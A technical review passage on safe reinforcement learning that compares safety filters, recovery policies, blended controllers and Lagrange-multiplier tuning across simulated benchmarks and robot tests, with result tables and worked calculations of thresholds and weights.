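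Wang and colleagues also compared safety critics and found that a critic of the random policy led to more reward and less cost than a critic of the recovery policy. This seems to go against the argument for RECREG, which is that the critic should evaluate the safety policy so that the filter doesn't intervene too early. The data may explain the difference, since a random policy runs into obstacles from every side. Its critic's risk estimates fell evenly with distance from an obstacle. Those of the recovery policy's critic did not, perhaps because a policy that avoids obstacles provides few examples of hitting them.

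### Moving the goal away from the safe policy's target

How strongly the two policies conflict usually depends on the task, so it is hard to vary on its own. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) vary it by changing the goal position in a task that involves balancing a pole on a cart. The safe policy is a fixed controller, designed from a model of the system, that always steers the cart to position 0. The task policy has to balance the pole at 0, 0.1 or 0.2 metres. The further the goal is from 0, the more the two policies disagree, while the safety rule stays the same.

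With a hard switch, the safe policy takes over whenever the safety margin falls to a threshold. Training went well when both policies aimed for 0. With the goal at 0.1 or 0.2 metres, overrides became less frequent for about 20,000 steps, then stopped declining. At about the same time, the task policy's critic error rose sharply and task performance worsened.

Cao and colleagues attribute this to three effects of an override. While the safe policy is in control, every action the task policy proposes leads to the same next state, so the critic cannot learn which proposals are better. The executed action also doesn't depend on the task policy, so the task policy receives no gradient for avoiding the next override. Finally, the abrupt change of controller makes the outcome jump at the threshold, and neural networks fit jumps badly. The timing of the rise in error is consistent with this account,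 but the experiment doesn't separate the three effects.

The result is consistent with the separation theorem because this switch is not a perfect filter. The switch depends only on the state, so below the threshold it also overrides proposals that would have been safe, including those from a task policy that has learned to brake in time.

Cao and colleagues' own system, AutoSafe, blends the two actions instead of switching:

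executed action = (1 - w) × task action + w × safe action.

The weight w depends on the safety margin m, which is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its boundary:

w = (e^(p(1 - m)) - 1) / (e^p - 1).

The number p sets how late the safe policy takes effect. Halfway to the boundary, the safe policy's weight w is 0.38 for p = 1 and 0.08 for p = 5. At the boundary, w is 1 for any p, so the safe policy has full control. A small network learns p together with the task policy. Blending the two policies also shrinks the random variation in the task policy's actions more and more closer to the boundary.

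AutoSafe trained steadily at all three goal positions. When the goal was further from 0, the system learned a larger p, which gave the safe policy less influence away from the boundary. Cao and colleagues then compared AutoSafe with the hard switch on four tasks, using five training runs each.

| Task | Return, hard switch | Violations, hard switch | Return, AutoSafe | Violations, AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
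| Cart and pole | 384.5 ± 127.9 | 0 | 477.7 ± 2.5 | 0 |
| Blood glucose control | -124.0 ± 4.1 | 0 | -131.2 ± 3.7 | 0 |
| Quadrotor | 17.5 ± 10.7 | 50.0 | 740.8 ± 27.2 | 0 |
| Four-legged robot | 1,880.5 ± 461.8 | 0.2 | 2,015.2 ± 757.7 | 0 |

AutoSafe did far better than the hard switch on the quadrotor. On the four-legged robot, the difference was small compared with the spread between runs, and on glucose control the hard switch did slightly better. So hard overrides don't always harm learning. AutoSafe also steps in earlier than the switch, learns how early to do so, and lets gradients pass through to the task policy. The comparison can't show which of these differences helped on the quadrotor.

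Blending a safe policy with a learned one is not enough to ensure safety. AdaLam, an earlier method, does this but adjusts the blending weight only to improve task performance. On the quadrotor it averaged about 47,000 violations, compared with about 2,400 for SAC without safety measures. Violations increased steeply as the learned weight on the safe policy fell. AutoSafe avoids this because no amount of task reward can lower w at the boundary.

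### What FAITH's ablations say about shared data

AutoSafe uses a fixed safe policy, whereas FAITH must learn its safety policy and task policy at the same time. Zhang and colleagues use four networks. A safety critic Q estimates the peak harm that will follow an action, and a backup policy learns to choose the action with the lowest estimate. A filter network corrects the actions that the task policy proposes, and the task policy learns from task reward alone.

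The critic's training target follows the discounted update of Fisac and colleagues, with the sign reversed so that higher values mean more harm. The filter minimizes

(executed action - proposal)² + λ × (amount by which Q exceeds -δ),

where δ is a safety margin and Q is the estimate for the executed action. If the proposal is acceptable, the best correction is none. Zhang and colleagues start the filter as a network that changes almost nothing and raise λ during training.

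The task policy learns with PPO, a standard algorithm that uses only fresh data. The other three networks learn from a large replay buffer that keeps old failures and near misses. The buffer also stores steps that the backup policy controls, but the task policy does not train on them.

Zhang and colleagues trained each method three times on the cart and on Car-Circle, a Safety Gym task in which a car earns reward by driving round a circle. From the last part of each run, they kept the safest of three saved versions. FAITH was safe in every test episode that began in a safe state, while every method they compared it with had violations on Car-Circle. Each test on the cart included 3,746 safe starts. Even with no failures in that many, a trained system's true failure rate could be as high as about 0.08 percent.

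They then removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over runs.

| Version | Cart: return | Cart: safe episodes (%) | Car-Circle: return | Car-Circle: safe episodes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | -220.64 ± 0.23 | 100 | 19.20 ± 0.71 | 100 |
| Task policy not trained through the filter | -230.45 ± 1.71 | 97.52 ± 2.74 | 8.96 ± 5.21 | 98.44 ± 2.07 |
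| No data from the backup policy | -221.63 ± 2.98 | 83.87 ± 27.92 | 18.17 ± 1.29 | 97.66 ± 3.41 |
| New task policy trained through a finished filter | -221.09 ± 0.22 | 99.98 ± 0.04 | 18.46 ± 1.39 | 100 |

Leaving the filter out of the task policy's training lowered the return by 53 percent on Car-Circle but only by about 4 percent on the cart, because unexpected corrections reduce the reward more on Car-Circle. On the cart, a policy trained without the filter pushes towards the limit, the filter brakes, and the cart ends up near the best safe position anyway. On Car-Circle, reward depends on keeping up speed along a curve. Each correction probably slows the car and takes it off its path, and a policy can plan for the corrections only if its training data include them.

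Safety fell slightly on both tasks too, probably because this task policy's unsafe proposals made the stored data worse for training the filter.

Removing the backup policy's data affected safety most on the cart. This can happen because the critic's target uses the estimated value of the backup policy's action in the next state, even if that action has never been tried there. If the critic wrongly predicts that an untried action is harmless, the backup policy, which is trained to minimize predicted harm, shifts towards that action. The target then uses the false estimate, so the critic starts to underestimate the harm in earlier states too. Letting the backup policy act occasionally adds the action's real outcome to the buffer and corrects the error. Ordinary filtered episodes seldom do this, because the filter keeps each action as close as possible to the task policy's choice.

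The cart's average return hardly changed, so the unsafe episodes probably crossed the limit only slightly. Car-Circle's safety rate fell by about 2 percentage points, but the spread was larger than the drop. Three runs are enough to show that missing backup data can cause failures, but too few to estimate how often.

On both Car-Circle and the cart, a task policy trained with a finished filter did no better than one trained while the filter was still changing.

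Zhang and colleagues also replaced the filter network with a direct search. At each step, the search tried 1,025 actions and chose the acceptable one closest to the proposed action. It was 18 times slower and no better on the cart, and on Car-Circle the share of safe episodes fell to 96.88 percent. The closest acceptable action usually lies at the edge of what the critic accepts, where small errors in its estimate matter most. A network that smooths over many states may be less exposed to them.

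### Benchmark results and missed targets

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* tests the separation theorem on two tasks with a simulated car. In Goal, the car drives to a target among four pillars, and in Circle, it drives fast along a circle inside a square wall. Oh and colleagues learned the filters beforehand and kept them fixed, then trained each task policy five times with SAC. They compared the results with those of CPO, a constrained method, and of SAC whose only safety measure was ending the episode after a violation.

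The filter that simulates each proposal had no violations, while the one that relies on a learned value function had some, though fewer than the unfiltered methods, CPO and SAC. Both filters led to returns at least as high as those of CPO and SAC. On Circle, the simulating filter led to clearly higher returns and faster learning than all the other methods. It made less difference to the speed of learning on Goal, where the shortest path often misses the pillars.

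These results are consistent with the theorem, but they can't confirm that the policies reached the best safe return, because nobody knows what that is for these tasks. The higher return on Circle must come from better learning within the available steps, since a filter cannot raise the best possible return.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested RECREG with ten runs per method on small environments where a table can hold every value. It met the required probability of safety in almost all of them and missed it mostly in the larger environments. Other methods, including Recovery RL, were less consistent, and some met the requirement only by giving up reward.

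The version of RECREG that is given the environment's probabilities also missed a target, although it should be the most reliable version. In Media Streaming, 95.1 percent of its episodes were safe, below the required 96 percent. If the figure covers the last 100 episodes of all ten runs, as in the main comparison, a policy that used its risk budget exactly would do this badly by chance about one time in twelve. The shortfall could also be more than chance, since both RECREG's guarantee and its running budget can let the total risk exceed the stated limit. ProbShield was safe in 99.0 percent of episodes on this task but had a lower return, -26.0 compared with RECREG's -21.4. On another task, ProbShield also missed its target, with 98.5 percent of episodes safe instead of 99 percent.

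Goodall and Belardinelli also built a neural network version of RECREG for the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. They trained it five times under each of two safety rules. One rule forbids running out of oxygen, being hit, or surfacing without a diver. The other requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG earned more reward than the methods compared with it and had few violations under both rules. But a good player would mostly follow the first rule anyway, and a learner with no safety measures also rarely broke it, so RECREG's low violation rate under that rule is weak evidence of how it handles conflict.

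Rao and colleagues tested JointSAC, which trains one policy on a joint value, in eleven environments with simulated walking robots and a pendulum. An adversary disturbed the robots throughout. They ran each of five trained policies for 300 test episodes. The target was zero cost, and JointSAC's average cost rounded to zero in seven environments and was at most 0.03 in the other four.

In five environments, at least one other method had a higher return than JointSAC. On Walker2d, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier had a return of 3,963 against JointSAC's 2,870, but its average cost was 0.25 while JointSAC's was zero. In three more of the five, the higher return also came with a higher cost. In the fifth, the pendulum, a safety filter and a Lagrangian method both reached the full return of 1,000 with zero cost, and JointSAC reached 999.4.

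The comparison with the safety filter is the most relevant to whether two policies are better than one. The filter also had zero cost in seven environments, but its worst average cost was 0.35, and its return was usually much lower. On Hopper, it had no violations and a return of 1,170, while JointSAC had a cost of 0.03 and a return of 3,267. Rao and colleagues say filters of this type correct a task policy that ignores safety. If their task policy did not train through the filter, some of the lost return has the same cause as FAITH's drop on Car-Circle, and a filter used as Oh and colleagues recommend might have come closer to JointSAC's return.

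### What simulation cannot show

A failure in a simulator wastes only computing time, and these methods fail many times during training. Even if SEditor had kept to its limit of one violation per 2,000 steps from the beginning, it could have committed 2,500 violations in 5 million training steps. No one could let a real robot hit obstacles that often. Reports of zero violations can also leave out part of the training. Oh and colleagues count violations only while the task policy learns, after the fallback policy and its value function have been trained in the simulator. AutoSafe's record of zero violations depends on a safe policy that engineers designed from a known model.

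A simulator also reports every violation correctly and immediately. In RECREG's small environments, each state is labelled safe or unsafe. FAITH and JointSAC need more detail than that, because they use a number for how far the system is from failure. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that this number is hard to specify outside a simulator. Yu and colleagues also had to replace Safety Gym's distance sensor, which detected only the centres of objects and divided the surroundings into 16 sectors, with one that detects shapes in 64 sectors. They argue that the original sensor left the robot with blind spots, so it could not have avoided every contact, however well it had learned.

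Even with better sensors and more careful counting, comparisons between new and older methods would still depend on how well the older ones were tuned. On the pendulum in Rao and colleagues' tests, the constrained method PCPO scored 35 out of 1,000, while a Lagrangian version of SAC scored the full 1,000. On the quadrotor in Cao and colleagues' tests, a Lagrangian method caused about 263,000 violations, over a hundred times as many as SAC with no safety measures. A safety method that does so much worse than none at all probably failed to train properly, so beating it is little evidence that one policy can handle both rewards.

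## Experiments that vary weights, multipliers and thresholds

How much task reward a system gives up for safety depends on numbers the designer sets, such as the filter's threshold, the weight on a penalty or how fast a multiplier adapts. Researchers usually choose these numbers by training with a range of values and comparing the results.

### The filter's threshold

With Sue and colleagues' growing penalty, zero is the ideal threshold if the critic's values are exact. Zero also worked for a learned critic on a simulated cart, because every state the critic rated above zero was in the true safe set. But the cart's target was within its limits, so task and safety hardly conflicted.

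In Sue and colleagues' second simulation, the task conflicts with safety. A Dubins car, a simple model of a car that can steer but not brake, drives at 1.2 metres per second in a square with 4-metre sides. It must stay out of a circle with a 1-metre radius in the middle, but the shortest path to its goal near one corner crosses that circle. The researchers trained each method ten times and measured safety over 100 episodes.

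| Method | Return | Safe episodes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy without a filter | 46.38 ± 20.37 | 1.7 ± 5.1 |
| Risk-sensitive policy | 13.37 ± 4.61 | 85.5 ± 13.8 |
| Task policy with filter | 7.08 ± 3.37 | 100 |
| Lagrangian method | 2.84 ± 2.34 | 100 |
| Fixed penalty for failure | -2.10 ± 8.49 | 100 |

The filter had the highest return of the three methods that were always safe. Its lead over the Lagrangian method is about three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The car earned the unfiltered return of 46.38 by breaking the rule in almost every episode, so that return is not a fair target. The best safe return is unknown, so the results don't show how much of the lost reward a better filter could recover.

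Sue and colleagues found the threshold in this test, 67.38, with a general search over settings. Raising the threshold made the car safer and lowered its return. The number means little outside this system. With a discount factor of 0.99, no state can have a value above 100, and a value of 67 corresponds to staying forever at about two thirds of the greatest possible distance from failure. With a discount factor of 0.95, no value can exceed 20, so a threshold of 67.38 would override every action. A designer who changes the discount factor, the safety reward or the critic therefore has to search for a new threshold.

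A new task policy can also require a new search. In theory, the filter works with any task policy, so Sue and colleagues tested it with several separately trained ones. Policies trained with the standard algorithms DDPG and TD3 were safe in every episode, and so was one that acted at random. A policy trained with PPO was safe in only 98.8 percent of episodes. Sue and colleagues attribute the failures to their safety policy, which picks its override actions partly at random. But the safety policy also did this with the other task policies, so the PPO policy probably also drove the car into states where the critic was less accurate.

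In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, a higher threshold means a looser filter. On a pole-balancing task, the system failed very often with a threshold of 70 but reached more of its possible goals. With a threshold of 30, it did not fail in any training run but reached very few goals. The paper also tested separate thresholds for the two policies, which should reduce rapid switching between them, but this made the system less stable, and equal thresholds were the safest.

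Tuning can't fully make up for a filter built on the wrong model. Zhang and colleagues tested a hand-designed filter that caps their cart's speed at a gain times the remaining distance to the limit, ignoring the time the cart needs to brake. With a gain of 3, no episode was safe. At that gain, the filter allows a speed of 1 when the cart is a third of a unit from the limit, but the cart needs half a unit to stop. A gain of 0.5 avoids this only by slowing the cart everywhere. With that gain, 99.95 percent of episodes were safe, but the return was -241.39, compared with -220.64 for FAITH.

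### The weight in the filter's loss

FAITH's penalty weight λ sets the balance between predicted harm and the size of the correction in the filter's loss. Zhang and colleagues tested four values for the maximum λ reaches during training.

| Maximum weight | Cart: return | Cart: safe episodes (%) | Car-Circle: return | Car-Circle: safe episodes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | -208.23 ± 10.46 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 18.98 ± 0.93 | 95.31 ± 5.63 |
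| One half | -220.45 ± 0.22 | 99.99 ± 0.01 | 18.50 ± 1.55 | 99.48 ± 0.90 |
| Full | -220.64 ± 0.23 | 100 | 19.20 ± 0.71 | 100 |
| Double | -221.42 ± 0.44 | 100 | 17.92 ± 0.88 | 100 |

On the cart, safety collapsed between half and a quarter of the full weight. A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the task policy proposes an acceleration of +1, but only full braking, at -1, is acceptable. The filter must then lower the action by 2. If each unit of correction reduces the predicted harm by 0.05, a correction of x leaves an excess of 0.1 - 0.05x, and the filter minimizes

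x² + λ(0.1 - 0.05x).

For corrections up to 2, the minimum is at x = 0.025λ. A weight of 80 gives the full correction of 2, and a larger weight changes nothing because the excess is already zero. A weight of 40 gives a correction of only 1, so the cart coasts towards the limit at constant speed. The required weight is larger when a single action has less effect on future harm, as in systems that act many times per second.

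The cart probably stopped just past the limit and did not drive on to the reward peak at p = 2, since its return improved by only about 6 percent. Any violation, however small, makes an episode count as unsafe, so a slightly weak filter can fail in every episode if the task always pushes the cart against the limit.

Too large a weight did much less harm than too small a weight. Doubling the weight lowered the cart's return by about 0.4 percent. Return on Car-Circle fell by 7 percent, but with three training runs this could be chance. A designer can therefore start with a large weight, halve it until safety suffers, and then go back to the previous weight or a larger one.

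### Penalties in the policy's own objective

A penalty in the task reward is harder to set. Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Constraint Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Safety-Critical Applications*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach a target without hitting obstacles or collapsing. They searched over penalty weights but found none that reduced collisions without losing too much task reward. Their penalty method averaged 69.7 collisions and a task reward of 1,134, while a version of Recovery RL averaged 6.5 collisions and a reward of 1,280.

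Some conflict remained even with the separate recovery policy. The policy had to avoid both obstacles and collapse, and Zhou and colleagues found that these two safety aims could require different actions.

They therefore added a term that weakens the task objective where the predicted risk is high. It multiplies the task value by e^(-κ × risk), where the risk is summed over all the safety rules. At a total risk of 0.5, the task value keeps 61 percent of its weight if κ is 1 and 22 percent if κ is 3. The larger κ led to more collisions, with an average of 4.4 compared with 2.9 for κ = 1, even though it weakens the task objective more. The smaller κ had slightly more collapses and a lower task reward. With several safety rules and two policies that learn together, changing a setting can have the opposite effect from the one its formula suggests, so a designer should test values above and below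 the chosen one.

The loss of task reward also varied between environments. On the four-legged robot, the method with κ = 3 earned 5 percent less reward than Recovery RL. In a driving simulator, it cut collisions from 0.24 to 0.08 but also cut the average reward from 125 to 83. The rewards varied widely over the three training runs, but a loss of a third is hard to reconcile with Zhou and colleagues' claim that their method does not significantly sacrifice task reward.

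A penalty that is large enough in theory can also stop a policy from learning the task. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent to cross an island on a grid without stepping into the water. After early failures, the agent assigned low values to almost every state and moved back and forth near its starting point until the episode ended. When each cell's distance from the water was added to its input, the agent learned to reach the goal. The penalty was the same in both cases, so the first agent failed because it couldn't tell which states were dangerous. Before lowering a penalty that makes a policy overly cautious, a designer can check whether the policy's inputs show where the danger is.

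### Weights on normalized rewards

Some algorithms rescale rewards before using them, which can change the effect of a weight. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, samples a group of attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how much more or less likely training makes that attempt.

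In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of combining a task reward with penalties. The first normalizes the weighted sum of the rewards and penalties. The second normalizes each part separately, then adds the weighted advantages. They tested both on a grid of 100 cells, a fifth of them lava. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, and they varied the weight on the penalty for touching lava from 0 to 1.

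With the summed reward, the smallest nonzero weight, 0.01, reduced lava contact almost to its minimum, so larger weights could reduce it only slightly further. With separate normalization, lava contact fell gradually as the weight rose, and the agent reached the goal more often.

Suppose all eight attempts in a group reach the goal, and four of them touch lava once. With a weight of 0.01, the summed rewards are 1 and 0.99. Their standard deviation is 0.005, so the normalized scores are +1 and -1. A weight of 0.5 would give the same scores. If the rewards are normalized separately, the lava scores are +1 and -1 before weighting and +0.01 and -0.01 afterwards, so the weight still matters. With summed rewards, the scores reflect the weights more closely when only some attempts reach the goal. As the agent improves, these mixed groups become rarer and the lava penalty increasingly determines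 the scores.

The same effect can weaken a safety rule. Girgis and colleagues trained a vision-language model to plan routes for a car. In one experiment, they gave a fixed weight of 0.8 to staying on the drivable area and 0.05 to general driving quality, which includes progress. In others, they used Lagrange multipliers with a target of 99 percent for each safety rule. The table gives results for real driving scenes.

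| Training | Stays on drivable area (%) | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.9 | 0.836 |
| Fixed weights, summed reward | 64.3 | 0.967 |
| Fixed weights, separate normalization | 76.5 | 0.890 |
| Multipliers, summed reward | 88.7 | 0.868 |
| Multipliers, separate normalization | 92.8 | 0.796 |

With fixed weights and a summed reward, the car left the drivable area more often after training than before, even though staying inside it had a high weight. This may be because, when every attempt in a group stays inside the area, only driving quality varies, and normalization scales those differences up to full strength. Girgis and colleagues did not test this explanation separately. Multipliers did better because they kept rising while the car was breaking the rule, but even the best version missed its 99 percent target.

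Separate normalization also makes the weights harder to interpret, because they apply to standard deviations instead of the original units. A weight of 2 no longer means that one violation offsets two units of reward. A target rate for violations, enforced with a multiplier, is easier to interpret.

### How fast a multiplier should move

After each round of training, the usual update is

new λ = max{0, λ + η × (cost - budget)},

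where η is the update rate. Suppose the budget is 25 and η is 0.01. The cost starts at 45 and falls by 2 per round, so it reaches the budget after ten rounds. By then, the excesses add up to 110 and λ has risen by 1.1. The multiplier is at its highest just when the violation ends, so it keeps pushing the cost down. It returns to its old value only after, for example, eleven rounds at a cost of 15. At that value the policy had been over budget, so the cost can rise again and the cycle repeats.

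Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized this update as *integral control*, an engineering rule that responds to the sum of past errors. They added a term for the current error and another for its rate of change. In the example, the current-error term falls to zero when the cost returns to 25, and the rate term responds before the cost crosses the budget. These additions damped the oscillations and gave the best results at the time on Safety Gym. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of other influences on the cost, such as the policy's own learning, and also reports less oscillation.

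The extra terms have their own weights, which also need tuning. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, a large starting value or update rate for the multiplier can lead to low reward, while small ones can lead to violations. Settings also transfer poorly between tasks. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) examined multipliers on eight tasks and found that results were highly sensitive to the multiplier's value. The cost limits also restricted the policy much more in some tasks than in others.

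Solving exactly for the multiplier for each policy does not help. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out that for a fixed policy, the exact multiplier is zero when the cost is under budget and the largest allowed value when it is over. With a budget of 25, a rise in cost from 24.9 to 25.1 would switch the penalty from zero to its maximum.

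Their method replaces this switch with a gradual response that can begin before the policy exceeds its budget. It adds the average cost of all episodes to a second average that gives more weight to episodes with high returns, and it applies a penalty if the sum exceeds the budget. If the budget is 25, the average cost is 15 and the weighted average is 20, the sum is 35, so the penalty applies. A parameter β limits how strongly the multiplier reacts to changes in these averages.

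Yu, Song and colleagues prove that training converges for small problems if β is small enough. But it finds the best policy within the budget only if β equals the best multiplier divided by the weighted average cost. The designer doesn't know the best multiplier, so this method also needs a search. In six of 18 vision-based game settings, the method earned more reward than the human baseline while staying within the budget on average.

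A multiplier can also depend on the state, so that the penalty is high near an obstacle and low elsewhere. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning (2026)* finds that using a neural network to set this multiplier makes oscillation worse. The network can spread a penalty to safe states near a hazard, or forget a penalty that is still needed, much as safety critics can forget failures.

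The budget can also change during training. *Safety Modulation (2025)* starts with a loose budget, because an untrained safety critic may penalize the policy too heavily, and tightens it in equal steps. For example, with a final budget of 25, a starting factor of 2 and a schedule of 100 rounds, the budget starts at 50 and reaches 37.5 halfway through. This suits a simulator but not a machine on which early violations cause damage.

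A designer can choose an update rate by plotting the cost and the multiplier together. If the cost swings around the budget and the multiplier peaks after the cost does, the rate is too high or the update needs damping. If the cost is still over budget at the end of training while the multiplier is slowly rising, the rate or the starting value is too low. Each plot should show a single training run, because averaging over runs can hide the swings.

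### Changing the gradients

Some methods use no weight or multiplier and instead change the update when the objectives conflict. The safety gradient here is the direction that lowers the safety cost fastest. If the task gradient is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (-0.8, 0.6), they conflict because their inner product, -0.8, is negative.

*Projection*, which Hao and colleagues also use, removes the part of the task gradient that opposes safety:

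(1, 0) - (-0.8) × (-0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, 0.48).

The projected task gradient is perpendicular to the safety gradient, so a small step along it leaves safety unchanged. The step still improves the task, but only 36 percent as fast as one along the original task gradient. Projecting the safety gradient in the same way gives (0, 0.6), and the average of the two projections, (0.18, 0.54), improves both objectives.

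Here the plain average of the original gradients, (0.1, 0.3), points in the same direction, so projection changes only the length of the step. Projection matters more when one gradient is much larger. If the task gradient is (10, 0), the plain average is (4.6, 0.3), which harms safety. The average of the projected gradients is (1.8, 2.7), which improves both task and safety.

*Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning (2024)* combines gradient projection with a band around the cost limit. According to *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation (2024)*, the policy learns only from the cost when the cost is above the band and only from the reward when the cost is below it. Inside the band, it uses both gradients and projects them if they are more than 90 degrees apart. In an ablation, this worked better than projection alone. The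 band's width is another setting to tune, because a narrow band makes the policy switch often between the two objectives and a wide one can delay an update that uses only the cost.

Liu, Mohit and Easwaran (2026), in *CAPO*, shorten or lengthen the task gradient instead of turning it. Their method predicts how a step along the task gradient will change the cost, using both the slope and the curvature of the cost. If the prediction is an increase, it multiplies the step by

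k = -2 × slope / curvature,

or by 1 if k is larger than 1. For a slope of -0.2 and a curvature of 1, the full step would raise the cost by 0.3, since the cost first falls and then rises. The formula gives k = 0.4, and the predicted change is zero.

However, the rule doesn't work as intended for the gradients in the projection example. The cost rises along the task gradient with a slope of 0.8. With a curvature of 1, k is -1.6, so the policy moves backwards and loses task reward. If the curvature is negative, k is above 1 whenever the rule applies, so the policy takes the full step and the predicted cost rises. If even the smallest step along the task gradient raises the cost, multiplying the step by a positive number can't remove the conflict, so the update has to change direction.

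Liu and colleagues tested CAPO on one Safety Gym task with a cost limit of 25. CAPO exceeded the limit less often than CPO, which stayed above it even after training had settled. However, CPO earned more reward throughout. Liu and colleagues attribute CAPO's lower reward to the conflict between earning reward and limiting cost, but backward steps could also explain it. Comparing CAPO with a version that projects the gradient would help distinguish these explanations.

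### Limiting the distance from a safe policy

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, start from a policy with a known failure rate and limit how far the task policy may depart from it. In every state, the task policy may make an action at most α times as likely as the safe policy does. An episode with T steps contains T such choices, so any sequence that ends in failure becomes at most α^T times as likely. If the safe policy fails with a probability of at most ε, the task policy fails with a probability of at most

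ε × α^T.

The designer can choose α before training and needs no model of the environment. However, the bound on the failure probability grows exponentially with episode length, so longer episodes require a smaller α. If the failure probability may rise to ten times its original bound, α can be 1.12 for an episode of 21 steps but only 1.02 for one of 100 steps.

Cloete and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal quickly without entering a hazard. They kept episodes short by letting the robot choose an action only a tenth as often as usual. They calculated from about 10,000 test episodes that the safe policy's failure probability was at most 0.9 percent. This upper bound rose to about 10 percent at α = 1.12 and became useless at about α = 1.25, where it reached 100 percent. At α = 1.12, the robot reached the goal only 2.1 percent faster.

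The actual failure rate rose much less. Tests with 1,000 episodes gave an upper bound of about 2.5 percent for values of α from 1 to 1.25. Even this bound overstates the risk, since at α = 1 the task policy is identical to the safe policy, for which the larger test had given 0.9 percent. Most of the difference probably comes from the smaller number of episodes.

At much larger values of α, the results depended on how the task policy was trained. Cloete and colleagues trained one task policy without regard to safety and applied the limit afterwards, and trained another with the limit in place. At α = 100, the first reached the goal 19.3 percent faster than the safe policy but failed much more often. The second was 14.3 percent faster than the safe policy, and its measured bound was still 2.5 percent. The mathematical guarantee ended at α = 1.25, so the evidence for the second policy's safety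 at α = 100 comes only from tests.

### Choosing a setting and testing it

A sweep can make an unsafe setting look safe by chance. Suppose a designer tries 20 thresholds, each with a true failure rate of 3 percent, and tests each in 100 episodes. A given threshold has about a 5 percent chance of showing no failures, but there is a 62 percent chance that at least one of the 20 will show none. The designer would then probably report a threshold with "100 percent safety", although the true rate is 97 percent for all of them.

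Oh and colleagues chose the threshold for one of their filters by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest return and the fewest violations. Using the same runs to evaluate the filter would tend to give results that are too favourable. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem when choosing among saved versions of their policies by using separate episodes for selection and evaluation.

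A designer can keep the two stages apart as follows:

1. Set the required safety level before looking at any returns, for example at most one failure in 100 episodes.
2. Try settings that differ by a factor of two, with several training runs for each. FAITH's safety on the cart collapsed within one such step, so larger steps could miss the change. For a threshold, steps of a tenth of the critic's range are more suitable.
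3. Discard every setting that misses the required level in any run. Among the rest, choose the one with the highest return, then move one step towards caution if the next setting was unsafe.
4. Fix the setting and train again with new random seeds. Test the new policies on episodes that played no part in the choice, including difficult starting states and, for a filter, task policies that it did not train with.
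5. If the test fails, return to the second step and use new episodes for the next test. Otherwise, the test episodes become part of the search.

The final test needs more episodes when the permitted failure rate is lower. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a policy fails in at most 1 percent of episodes takes 299 independent episodes without a failure. For a limit of 0.1 percent, it takes 2,995. These figures apply to one trained policy, so a designer who plans to retrain the system must also test how much safety varies between training runs.

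## Tests on robots

A simulator can run hundreds of test episodes in minutes, while a robot may need hours, and each failure can damage it. Most researchers therefore train both policies in simulation and run only the finished system on the robot. Some then count successes and failures. Others show a few successful runs, from which readers learn that the system can work on hardware but not how often it fails.

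### Learning on the robot itself

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, trained a task policy on a real four-legged robot. A recovery policy took over whenever the robot came close to falling. It returned control only when a simplified model of the robot predicted that the task policy would stay out of danger for a set number of steps, which reduces rapid switching between the two. Each step under the recovery policy also lowered the task reward by 1, so the task policy learned to avoid takeovers. The robot fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes, and its energy efficiency improved by 34 percent in one task. But the recovery policy was fixed in advance, so only the task policy was learning.

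Recovery also complicates the task policy's updates, because a different controller runs part of each episode. *SafeExplorer* counts the reward from the whole episode but updates the task policy only on the steps that the task policy controlled. With this method, a simulated four-legged robot had 21 times fewer falls during training than with standard PPO. The method needs a working recovery controller from the start and has only been run in simulation, with more training steps than a real robot could easily collect.

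### The margin for an inaccurate simulator

Sue and colleagues tested their filter on a soft silicone limb that bends when electric current heats one of four metal coils. The coils cool only passively, so heat from earlier current can keep bending the limb. The safety critic receives the limb's angles and their rates of change but not the coils' temperatures, so two states that give it identical inputs can develop differently.

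Sue and colleagues built a simulator by recording random movements of the limb and fitting a model to them. Their best model had a typical error of about 15 degrees. The safety policy was trained in this simulator and then had to keep the real limb within 30 degrees of upright, so the typical error was about half the permitted deviation.

The real limb needed a threshold of 90 instead of the theoretical 0. With that setting, all recorded paths stayed within the limit. Sue and colleagues call the resulting filter very conservative.

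The slower the limb straightens, the more this margin restricts its movement. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the safety reward falls steadily from 1 when the limb is upright to 0 at 30 degrees. Staying upright forever is then worth 100, so a threshold of 90 allows a total loss of 10. If the limb takes 40 steps to straighten at a steady rate, the filter allows a bend of about 17 degrees. If it takes 100 steps, the filter allows only about 8 degrees. In both cases, the filter would rule out a task that needs a bend of 25 degrees, although the safety rule permits that bend.

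The task in this test was a fixed 33-second sequence of movements meant to trace a diamond, so there was no task policy that could adapt to overrides or change the data for the safety policy. The test shows that a safety policy can tolerate a large simulator error if the margin is large enough, but it does not test co-training on hardware. Sue and colleagues also give no figure for how much of the diamond the limb still traced.

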